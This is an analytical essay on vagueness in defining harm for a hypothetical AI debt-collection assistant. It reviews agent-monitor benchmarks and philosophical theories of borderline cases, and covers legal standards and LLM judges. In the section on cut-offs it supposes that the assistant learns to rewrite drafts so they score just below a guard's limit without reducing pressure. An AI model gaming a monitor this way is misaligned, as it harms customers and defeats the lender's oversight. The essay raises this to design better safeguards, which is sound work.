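Real systems seldom have a measure as convenient as a pressure score, so developers often use a language model to monitor an agent's actions. Judging single steps and judging whole runs are partly separate skills. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do both. It correctly judged 84.8% of single actions and 83.0% of completed runs, averaged over several benchmarks. An earlier monitor, TS-Guard, scored 84.0% on actions and 71.5% on runs, while another, AgentDoG, scored 52.5% on actions and 74.1% on runs. The action and run scores come from different benchmarks, so the gap between one monitor's two scores is only a rough guide, but TS-Guard was clearly better than AgentDoG on actions and slightly worse on runs.

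A monitor also has to intervene at the right time. For *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built 1,139 simulated runs in which an agent gradually gets into danger. In each run they marked the turn with the first sign of risk and the turn at which harm would become irreversible. Monitors read the runs turn by turn and earned full marks if they stopped the agent between those two points and named the type of risk. The best of 16 models, GPT-4o, did this in 40.74% of runs. On average, the models stopped the agent too early, before any sign of risk, in 46.61% of runs and too late in only 0.44%. The test didn't include the strongest models now available, and a model could miss full marks by naming the wrong risk even if it intervened at the right time.

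Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a monitor to let the agent continue before a risk is visible, to ask a question while clarification can still help, and to stop the agent before the harm happens. They tested it on 4,033 runs from five benchmarks, and marked the last step at which stopping would still prevent the harm:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs never interrupted |
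|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| StepSafe (larger version) | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepSafe (smaller version) | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |

AgentDoG and ShieldAgent miss few unsafe runs because they interrupt most of the safe ones. The other monitors fail to stop between about a fifth and a third of unsafe runs in time. Zheng and colleagues say that StepGuard is not a formal safety guarantee. Small error rates matter more in long runs. If a monitor had a 1% chance of wrongly stopping each safe step, independent of the other steps, it would interrupt 63% of safe runs with 100 steps.

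We may learn little from these tests about harm that builds up as slowly as it does in the 100-message conversation. Zheng and colleagues generated their training runs only from plans with exactly one unsafe action. Sun and colleagues also marked particular turns as decisive, as did Gu and colleagues. Singling out one step makes sense when an agent deletes a file or sends a payment. In the debt collector's conversation, any message from the 40th to the 80th could be the point where it becomes harmful, so labeling one of them as decisive would be arbitrary.

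Evidence about people is harder to collect. Li, Jiang and Liu point out that a change in a user over time doesn't show that the AI system caused it, and call for studies with proper baselines and repeated measurements. They cite a four-week chatbot trial that found no significant effects from the types of use the researchers assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers hadn't randomized the amount of use, so the extra use may not have been the cause. To test whether each message adds half a point to customers' distress, the lender would have to randomize how many messages they receive, within the range everyone accepts, and measure their distress before and after.

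## Deciding where the borderline region itself begins

Most of the guarantees so far depend on the convenient assumption that 40 is the lowest acceptable threshold in the invented debt-collection example. Nobody could say why a threshold of 40 is acceptable and one of 39 isn't, just as nobody could say why harm begins at exactly 50. "Acceptable threshold" is therefore vague too, which is the higher-order vagueness that the example has left out until now.

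The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of twilight, which separates day from night but has no clear beginning. Adding a category for early twilight, or any finite number of further categories, would only move the problem. Keefe (2015), in *Modelling higher-order vagueness*, explains that people turn to borderline cases to avoid a sharp line between two categories, so it doesn't help to end up with three categories divided by equally sharp lines.

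Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion, partly because people don't talk about "borderline borderline cases". Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people rarely say "a million million" or "I know that I know" either, because the repetition is confusing, but these phrases still make sense. Whichever side is right, the lender's engineers still have to enter a number for the edge of the borderline range.

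### "Definitely" and "definitely definitely"

A conversation is *mild* if it is not harmful. If the range of possible thresholds is fixed at 40 to 60, "definitely mild" applies to scores below 40. "Definitely definitely mild" applies to the same scores, because the range is the same whichever threshold one starts from.

Logicians represent higher-order vagueness by letting the range vary. In the definition given by Cobreros (2011), in *Supervaluationism and Fara's argument concerning higher-order vagueness*, a relation R determines which precisifications are admissible from the standpoint of which others:

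"Definitely A" is true on a precisification w if and only if A is true on every precisification v such that wRv.

Every precisification is admissible relative to itself, so whatever is definitely true is also true. A case is borderline if it is neither definitely A nor definitely not A. It is a borderline case of a borderline case if it is neither definitely borderline nor definitely not borderline.

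Suppose people could reasonably put the lower edge of the range at 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42. A conversation is definitely mild if its score is below the edge:

| Pressure score | Edges that make it definitely mild | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | All five | Definitely definitely mild |
| 38 | 39 to 42 | Borderline case of "definitely mild" |
| 39 | 40 to 42 | Borderline case of "definitely mild" |
| 40 | 41 and 42 | Borderline case of "definitely mild" |
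| 41 | 42 | Borderline case of "definitely mild" |
| 42 | None | Definitely not definitely mild |

But the list of edges is also exact, and nobody could say why it starts at 38 rather than 37. *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings* (Bobzien, 2013) quotes Mark Sainsbury's count of the boundaries and categories that result. First-order vagueness has two boundaries and three categories, second-order has four and five, and nth-order has 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ + 1. The seventh order would have 129 categories, but there are only 101 whole-number pressure scores to put in them.

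In *Tolerance and higher-order vagueness*, Pagin suggests that "definitely" is an intensifier, which shifts a word's range along its scale. This suits a pressure score well. If "harmful" began at 50 and each "definitely" raised the threshold by 5 points, "definitely definitely harmful" would begin at 60. An engineer could easily program this, but would have to choose the size of each shift.

### The gap principles

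We can express the vagueness of "mild" by saying that no definitely mild conversation is immediately followed by one that is definitely not mild. Philosophers call this a gap principle, because it leaves a gap for borderline cases. Wright (1992), in *Is Higher Order Vagueness Coherent?*, shows that including "definitely" avoids the sorites paradox that follows from the simpler claim that no mild conversation is immediately followed by one that isn't mild.

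If "definitely mild" has no sharp boundary either, a second gap principle should hold. If a conversation at n is definitely definitely mild, then one at n + 1 is not definitely not definitely mild. The fixed range from 40 to 60 violates this principle, because 39 is definitely mild however many times one repeats "definitely", and 40 is definitely not definitely mild. Writing D for "definitely" and Dᵏ for k repetitions of it, the general principle is:

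If DDᵏ(n is mild), then not D(not Dᵏ(n + 1 is mild)).

There is one such principle for each k, starting from 0.

Wright derives a paradox from the second principle and a rule called DEF, which says that whatever follows from premises that all begin with "definitely" is definitely true. Together they imply that if a conversation at n + 1 is definitely not definitely mild, so is one at n. A single definite borderline case at 50 would then mean that no conversation below it is definitely mild, not even one at p = 0. But the proof uses conditional proof and reductio in ways that supervaluationists already reject.

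Delia Graff Fara published an argument in 2003 that avoids those steps. It needs only the gap principles and D-introduction, a rule that allows one to infer "definitely A" from A. Applied to whole-number pressure scores, the version that Cobreros sets out goes like this:

1. A conversation at 100 is not mild. By D-introduction, it is definitely not mild.
2. By the first gap principle, a conversation at 99 is not definitely mild.
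3. By D-introduction, it is definitely not definitely mild.
4. By the second gap principle, a conversation at 98 is not definitely definitely mild.
5. After 100 gap principles, it follows that D¹⁰⁰(0 is mild) is not true.
6. But a conversation at 0 is mild, and 100 uses of D-introduction give D¹⁰⁰(0 is mild). This is a contradiction.

Fara illustrates this by imagining someone holding the first conversation in the series in one hand and the last in the other. Each gap principle requires the second hand to move one place towards the first. Together the principles require 100 moves, but there are only 99 conversations in between. Recording scores to one decimal place makes the argument longer but doesn't avoid the problem.

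### Which step to give up

Wright concludes that we must find fault with the gap principles or with the rule about "definitely", or else accept that higher-order vagueness is paradoxical.

D-introduction is hard for a supervaluationist to give up because it is globally valid. But Cobreros rejects the rule on the grounds that supertruth is also vague. Suppose the admissible thresholds are 40 and 38 from the standpoint of 40, and 38 and 36 from the standpoint of 38. From the standpoint of 40, a conversation at 37 is mild on every admissible threshold. But on one of those thresholds, 38, it isn't definitely mild, because 36 is admissible from the standpoint of 38 and would make it harmful. So from the standpoint of 40, "mild" is true but "definitely mild" isn't.

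Cobreros calls the resulting kind of validity *regional*, and uses a series of four people to show that the gap principles are consistent under it. At every level of "definitely", the first person is tall and the last is not. Without D-introduction, a borderline case doesn't have to be definitely borderline, so the same case can fill the gap at several levels.

Epistemicists can reject the same rule for a different reason. If "definitely" means roughly that people can know something, a conversation can be mild without being definitely mild. Each added "definitely" subtracts another margin for error, so with enough of them, even a conversation at p = 0 fails to be "definitely ... definitely mild". Bobzien (2015), in *Columnar Higher-Order Vagueness, or Vagueness is Higher-Order Vagueness*, counts this against Williamson's theory. Cobreros also thinks some cases should be definite at every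 level, such as that a man with no hair is bald.

Incurvati and Schlöder (2021), in *Meta-inferences and Supervaluationism*, keep D-introduction and reject the gap principles, in the sense that they refuse to assert them. They don't call the principles false, because that would mean that a definitely mild conversation can be next to a definitely harmful one. They add that nobody can correctly assert of any particular pair that it contains such a jump.

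They also have to answer Elia Zardini's argument, which derives the first gap principle from the existence of a borderline case without using D-introduction. They reply that two names for the same thing are not always interchangeable after "definitely", since "that person" and "that basketball player" can bring in different standards of tallness. This reply is much less convincing for the debt collector, because a conversation at p = 45 has the same score whatever we call it, and engineers rely on substituting equals for equals.

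Bobzien holds that every borderline case is borderline at every order, and every clear case is clear at every order. "Clear" here means that suitably qualified people can tell, and it takes the place of "definitely". No borderline case is clearly borderline, so Fara's argument fails at the first borderline case it reaches. If a conversation at 59 is borderline, it is not clearly mild, but it doesn't follow that it is *clearly* not clearly mild.

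Keefe objects that this theory divides a series into three sharply bounded groups, with a last clear case. Bobzien accepts the boundaries but says they are harmless, because "clear" is a technical term and nobody can discover where they lie. Keefe replies that a theory of a technical term may not describe ordinary borderline cases. The theory also treats the two ends of the borderline region alike. A conversation at 41 might be clearly mild and one at 59 clearly harmful, but Bobzien has to say that both are borderline in all the same ways. This seems a serious loss, since anyone reading the two conversations would worry more about the second.

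Keefe's *Theories of Vagueness* (2000) instead treats "admissible precisification" as vague, so the language supervaluationists use to state their theory is vague too. Describing that language precisely would require a further language, which would also be vague, and so on. There may then be no definite answer to whether "never harmful" is supertrue of an assistant whose worst conversation peaks at 39.5. This avoids inventing a sharp boundary, but an engineer still wouldn't know which thresholds to check.

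### Why 0.50 rather than 0.51?

Fuzzy logic has its own form of the problem. The degree of "harmful" at p = 50 is 0.50 only because the lower edge of the borderline region is at 40. If the edge were at 39.6, the degree would be 0.51. So someone who can't justify choosing 40 over 39.6 can't justify choosing 0.50 over 0.51.

The curve rises smoothly between 40 and 60, but it also has sharp ends. "Harmful" is completely false at 40 and slightly true just above it. Keefe says the most obvious way for a degree theorist to define "definitely" is "true to degree 1". Under that definition, "definitely harmful" begins at exactly 60.

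A natural response is to replace each degree with an interval. If the lower edge is anywhere from 38 to 42 and the upper edge anywhere from 58 to 62, the degree of "harmful" at p = 50 is between 0.4 and 0.6. Engineers can calculate the interval for "A and B" by applying the t-norm to the two lower ends and then to the two upper ends. To require that "not harmful" is at least 0.7 true, they check the least favourable curve, which allows scores up to 44 instead of 46.

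The calculated intervals can be wider than necessary. With the minimum as the t-norm, "harmful and not harmful" gets an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 at p = 50, although no single curve gives it more than 0.5. The method is therefore cautious but still sound. The larger difficulty is that 0.4 and 0.6 are exact numbers too, so someone can ask why the interval doesn't start at 0.39.

### What a program can check

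| Approach | What engineers can compute | What they must make sharp |
|---|---|---|
| Keefe's vague metalanguage | Nothing, until "admissible" has exact limits | The set of thresholds |
| Bobzien's columns | Three categories: clear at either end and borderline between | Both edges, which nobody can discover |
| Cobreros's regional validity | What holds from the standpoint of each threshold | Which thresholds are admissible from which |
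| Repeated margins for error | A stricter limit for each level of knowledge | The margin and the number of levels |
| Fuzzy intervals | The lowest and highest degree of truth | The possible positions of each edge |

Engineers have to choose something exact before a program can use any of these approaches, but the approaches differ in how openly that choice is made.

Bobzien distinguishes two everyday uses of "borderline" that are easy to confuse. People sometimes mean that they can't tell whether a patch of colour is blue. When they are sorting patches into boxes, they may instead mean that a patch belongs in a third box between blue and green. A guard that refers every score from 40 to 59 to staff has a third box of this kind. The box's edges are exact because the engineers set them, but those edges don't show exactly where people stop being able to tell.

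### How far can the range widen?

Since the engineers can't justify the exact range, they should report how much their result depends on it. After checking the thresholds from 40 to 60, they can widen the range until the result changes. Suppose they have proved that p never exceeds 37, and that some conversation reaches 37. The assistant is then never harmful on any threshold above 37, so they can lower the bottom of the range from 40 to just above 37 without changing the result.

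For "never harmful", the highest score that the assistant can reach gives the answer immediately:

| Highest score reached | Result for thresholds from 40 to 60 | How far the range can widen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Met | Lower edge can fall by almost 20 points |
| 37 | Met | Lower edge can fall by almost 3 points |
| 39.5 | Met | Lower edge can fall by almost half a point |
| 45 | Gap | Any distance |
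| 65 | Violated | Upper edge can rise by 5 points |

Widening the range never removes a gap, because the thresholds that give different verdicts are still in the range. The test is most useful for distinguishing among assistants that meet the requirement. Without it, the first three would get the same certificate, even though the one that reaches 39.5 fails if a threshold of 39 turns out to be acceptable.

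If the weights on different harms are uncertain too, the engineers should widen both ranges together. Suppose the worst conversation scores 45 for distress and 20 for financial loss, so its combined score is 20 + 25w, where w is the weight on distress and is initially assumed to be at most 0.7. The threshold can fall to just above 37.5 if w stays within that range, and w can rise to almost 0.8 if the threshold stays at 40. But the assistant fails if w is 0.79 and the threshold is 38, because the score is then 39.75. The engineers should report the full condition, that the threshold must be above 20 + 25w, because reporting the two limits separately would make the result look more secure than it is.

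People who disagree about where the borderline region begins can still accept some of the test's results. One person may put the lower edge at 38 and another at 40, but both can accept that an assistant whose scores never exceed 37 is never harmful. In the earlier table of possible edges, all its conversations are definitely definitely mild. Sampling error doesn't change the result either, since the invented panel of 100 raters put the lower edge between 37.5 and 42.5.

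It doesn't settle whether almost 3 points is enough. Asking more raters would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't show how much dissent a clear case can have. If the engineers allowed 1% dissent instead of 5%, the lower edge would fall to 35. The assistant that reaches 37 would then no longer meet the requirement, and the result would be a gap.

A fixed safety margin doesn't solve the problem of higher-order vagueness, because it only moves the sharp line. Suppose the lender requires every score to stay at least 3 points below the lowest acceptable threshold of 40. An assistant that reaches 36.9 then passes and one that reaches 37.1 fails, but nobody can say why the line should be at 37 rather than 36 or 38. A second margin would move the line to 34, and after 14 margins no score would be low enough to pass. A margin is still a good way to allow for measurement errors of a known size.

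The widening test avoids this regress because 37 is a fact about the assistant, not a claim about where harm begins. If the score and the model are accurate, a regulator who would start the range at 35 and one who would start it at 40 can both use this figure. Each still has to decide whether to approve the assistant.

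## Ruling on borderline cases in practice

A verifier can report a gap and leave borderline cases undecided, but the assistant can't. If it has drafted a message that would bring p to 50, it must either send or withhold it, and neither choice is right on every acceptable threshold. The lender can stipulate a cut-off, block all such drafts to be safe, give the assistant rules of interpretation, or pass the drafts to a member of staff.

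### What each method costs

Suppose the invented assistant writes 200 borderline drafts a week, 10 at each whole-number score from 40 to 59. Sending a harmful message costs £10 in distress and complaints, blocking a harmless one costs £2, and a staff review costs £3. Half the drafts at each score are for customers who have told the lender they are ill or out of work. The interpretive rule is to resolve doubts in these customers' favour, so the assistant blocks all their borderline drafts and uses a cut-off of 50 for everyone else.

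The weekly cost depends on which threshold for "harmful" is correct:

| Method | Threshold of 40 | Threshold of 50 | Threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 50 | £1,000 | £0 | £200 |
| Cut-off at 43 | £300 | £140 | £340 |
| Block everything from 40 | £0 | £200 | £400 |
| Interpretive rule | £500 | £100 | £300 |
| Refer everything to staff | £600 | £600 | £600 |

A cut-off at 50 has the highest possible cost in the table, even though it looks neutral because it is in the middle of the range. It sends 100 drafts with scores from 40 to 49, all of which are harmful if the threshold is 40. A missed harm costs five times as much as a wrongly blocked message, so a lower cut-off is better, and 43 has the smallest worst-case cost. It is also close to the cheapest on average if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60. Sending is cheaper than blocking only when the probability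 of harm is below one in six, which in this case means a score below about 43.3. If a missed harm cost £50, the best cut-off would be about 41. These cut-offs depend on the costs, so a cut-off of 43 is no evidence that harm begins at 43.

Referral makes little sense here because a £3 review costs more than wrongly blocking a message. But if a draft warns a customer about a court hearing on Friday and blocking it would cost £50, the review is worth paying for, provided the reviewer answers before Friday. The lender also has to decide what happens to a draft while it awaits review.

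The table generously assumes that reviewers always apply the correct threshold. Reviewers who misapply it can still notice things the score leaves out, give reasons and take responsibility. But if a reviewer releases a draft that brings p to 50, a theorem that p never reaches 40 no longer covers that conversation. The engineers should therefore state that the theorem applies only to messages sent without staff approval.

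Cases can also cluster just below a cut-off. The University of Texas at Austin's textbook gives a rule under which employees can retire once their age and years of service add up to at least 80. An employer wanting to avoid pension costs could dismiss people at 79. If training rewards the assistant for getting messages past a guard that blocks at 50, it may learn to rewrite the 100 blocked drafts so that they score 49. The lender would then send all 200 messages, and the cost at a threshold of 40 would double to £2,000. Blocking everything that scores 40 or more would move the rewritten drafts to 39, a score everyone accepts. Neither cut-off helps if the assistant finds wording that lowers the score without reducing the pressure, so the lender should have people check some of the messages just below the cut-off.

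Vague rules are harder to exploit in this way. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes Seana Shiffrin's argument that some uncertainty in traffic rules keeps drivers attentive. It also describes evidence that removing some road markings and signals can reduce speeds and accidents. This is a reason to keep some standards vague for people, although a guard still needs an exact condition.

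### Vague standards in law

Judges also have to decide borderline cases. In the United States, they can strike down a law, usually a criminal one, as void for vagueness. Dong and colleagues quote the principle that "men of common intelligence cannot be required to guess at the meaning" of a law. The doctrine also protects people from arbitrary enforcement. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on gathering on a pavement and behaving in a way "annoying" to passers-by.

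The void-for-vagueness doctrine doesn't require laws to be free of borderline cases. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause about crimes that present a "serious potential risk" of injury, but it didn't object to standards such as "substantial risk" when judges apply them to what a defendant actually did. The clause was too vague partly because judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime and estimate its risk. A verifier is in a similar position, since "never harmful" covers conversations that haven't happened yet. That is a good reason to define "harmful" exactly before the proof, even if a human reviewer could manage with the ordinary word.

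The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues in *Vagueness in Law* (2000) that a legal system can't eliminate vagueness. Laws have to deal with matters such as child neglect, for which any exact rule would be arbitrary and would miss many cases. Endicott imagines a million organisers of outdoor parties charged under an English law against music likely to cause "serious distress" to local people. Each party is imperceptibly quieter than the one before. The court has to convict some organisers and acquit others, although no two neighbouring cases differ enough to justify different verdicts. Endicott thinks the rule of law is still possible, because judges have a duty to settle disputes even when the law leaves the answer open.

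Precedent makes later rulings more predictable. Suppose the lender's staff rule that a conversation at 52 is harmful and one at 45 is not. If later decisions must be consistent with these rulings, only the whole-number thresholds from 46 to 52 remain. But if another reviewer rules that a conversation at 54 is not harmful, no threshold fits all the rulings, so someone has to be able to overrule a reviewer. Early rulings can also become hard to change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that some judges decide cases on narrow grounds to leave larger questions open.

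### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act contains a vague standard that applies directly to AI systems. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 5(1)(a) bans a system if:

- it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- the objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
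- this causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- the result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, someone significant harm.

"Materially", "appreciably", "reasonably likely" and "significant" all have borderline cases. The amendments of July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left this ban unchanged but added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. If a system isn't intended to produce such material, the ban on supplying it depends partly on whether it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which is also a vague standard. The new bans took effect on December 2, 2026, and large companies that violate them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

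The European Commission published guidelines on the original bans in February 2025. They are well over 100 pages long, according to Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). They are not binding, and LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

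Lawyers can still disagree about the basic conditions. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and that for manipulative techniques the provider or deployer must *intend* to cause significant harm. This intent requirement is hard to reconcile with the Act's words "objective, or the effect". Under recital 29, such an intention isn't necessary, so a lender would be unwise to rely on its good intentions.

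The ban applies only if all its conditions hold, so a verifier needs to prove only that one of them fails on every acceptable reading. If no conversation causes any harm, for example, none causes significant harm. But proving that p stays below 40 doesn't rule out harm, because a gentle message can still persuade someone to accept a ruinous repayment plan. The lender also has to consider Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". This second ban might cover some people in debt, and it doesn't require a manipulative technique.

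### Interpretive rules for AI

Legal systems also limit judges' discretion with rules of interpretation. Under the rule of lenity, for example, American courts resolve serious doubts about the meaning of a criminal law in the defendant's favour. AI developers use constitutions, which are lists of principles in ordinary language, to train and evaluate their systems. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether rules similar to those used in law make language models apply a constitution more consistently.

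They asked a panel of models whether a response complied with a rule, and measured ambiguity as the entropy of the answers:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of judges who gave answer y. With five judges, yes-or-no answers and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if one dissents and 0.97 if they split three to two. Like the DELTA score, the entropy measures disagreement whatever its cause.

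In one study, five open models judged 1,000 real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from a constitution published by Anthropic. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, the share was above 85%.

They then took the five rules with the most disagreement and told the judges how to interpret them, using 12 strategies based on legal practice. One strategy was to read the rule narrowly, according to its text, and another was to read it broadly, according to its purpose. Across 5,000 conversations, judges without instructions had the highest or nearly the highest entropy on every rule. The best strategy varied, and only a few strategies helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

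Restricting the set of permitted strategies can increase the entropy of the answers, although He et al. argue that it can't. Suppose ten strategies lead to "yes" and two lead to "no", which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the restriction leaves two strategies for each answer, the entropy rises to 1 bit. Engineers therefore have to test a strategy on their own rule before adopting it.

The researchers also had a small model rewrite the rules. In one version, it proposed ten revisions per round, and the program kept the one with the lowest entropy. Another version used reinforcement learning, with a penalty for changing too much of the text. To measure entropy, they gave a single judge model each of the 12 strategies in turn. These are three of the five rules they revised:

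| Original requirement | Entropy | Revised requirement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |

Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the original rule about torture, read literally, requires every response to oppose torture, so a soup recipe breaks that rule and satisfies the revised one. The judges may agree more partly because the new rule is easier to satisfy. He and colleagues acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intentions. For example, the lender could reduce the entropy to 0 by forbidding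 all messages.

### Different verdicts from the same constitution

A constitution can also be unclear about how to combine its principles. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied constitutions that language models had inferred from people's choices between two chatbot responses. They report two agreement rates of about 73%, which measure different things:

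| What differed | Agreement | After improving the principles |
|---|---|---|
| The method of combining the same principles: a language model's overall judgment or a majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| The model applying a single principle | 72.2% | 73.0% |

The second row covers only cases where both models marked the principle as applicable. With two responses to choose from, random choices would agree half the time. A single model repeated its earlier answer only 80.5% of the time, so some of the disagreement between models comes from each model's inconsistency. The figures are averages over three datasets and six models, and none of the models is among the strongest now available. They also concern preferences between responses in general, so agreement about harm could be higher or lower.

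Improving the principles mainly made them easier to combine. Afterwards, a majority vote of the principles matched people's choices 64.6% of the time, nearly as often as a language model that read the whole constitution (65.5%). This helps verification because engineers can write a majority vote into a formal specification, whereas nobody has written down how the language model weighs the principles. However, a model still has to supply the verdict on each principle.

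### A language model as the harm predicate

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several reasonable interpretations and a language model settles on one, bypassing the discussion that people would normally have. Their term also covers vagueness. A policy may define "harmful content" clearly and still leave it unclear whether many posts are harmful enough to remove. If a model has to answer "yes" or "no", nobody can tell from the answer that a case was close. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen library books for depictions of "sex acts". A one-word answer about the Bible would not show that it is a borderline case.

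They also criticize He and colleagues for treating disagreement between models as noise. They argue that if reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity, agreement between models could be worse than disagreement, because it would create a false impression of consensus. This is a good objection to using entropy as the only measure of a rule's quality. The lender still needs one decision per message, but it can record which decisions were close.

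Suppose the engineers define "harmful" as whatever a language model labels harmful. If they fix the model's version, the prompt and the random choices in its output, each message gets exactly one answer, so the label is a predicate in the formal sense. They can easily prove that the assistant never sends a message labeled harmful, because the guard runs the model on every message. The verification will never report a gap, because the predicate has no borderline cases.

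But the theorem is only about the model's labels, so it doesn't rule out harmful messages that the model labels harmless. Anyone who reads the specification can see a threshold of 50, while the model's threshold is hidden in its weights. The model may not have a consistent threshold. It could label a message harmful and a harsher version harmless, which would break a penumbral connection. Engineers should test it on series of messages that get steadily harsher, and repeat the tests whenever they change the model or the prompt, since either change creates a new predicate.

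A better design lets the predicate return "unclear". Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a moderation system, presented by Dave Willner, in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system treats the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. The lender could do this with several models as well as several wordings. It could expect many referrals if its rule were as unclear as the worst ones in He and colleagues' study. Unanimous verdicts wouldn't prove that a case was clear, because the models may share a bias.

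### What a verification report should state

Readers of a verification report need enough information to tell which decisions the engineers made before the proof began. For an assistant that blocks every borderline draft, the lender's invented report could include these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Predicate | A conversation is harmful if its pressure score, from version 3 of the scoring software, is at least t. |
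| Range of precisifications | Every t from 40 to 60, based on 100 raters and allowing 5% dissent in a clear case. |
| Result | In the model, no conversation goes above 39 unless staff approve a message. |
| Treatment of gaps | The assistant withholds drafts that would bring p to between 40 and 59. This may block up to 200 harmless messages a week. |
| Who rules | The complaints manager can release a draft about a legal deadline, must decide within two hours and records the reason. Customers can appeal to an outside reviewer. |

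If a language model supplies the predicate, the first entry should also give the model's version, its prompt and how often its answers contradict each other. The report should explain how to interpret the predicate in unforeseen cases, such as a conversation with a customer's AI agent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) treats the method of interpretation and the level of assurance as separate design decisions, and a formal guarantee settles only the level of assurance.

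The person who rules on borderline cases shouldn't be someone whose pay depends on how much debt the assistant collects. The lender should also review the rulings regularly. If the manager keeps releasing drafts at 45 and customers rarely object, the lender may raise the guard's limit, and the engineers would then have to repeat the proof.
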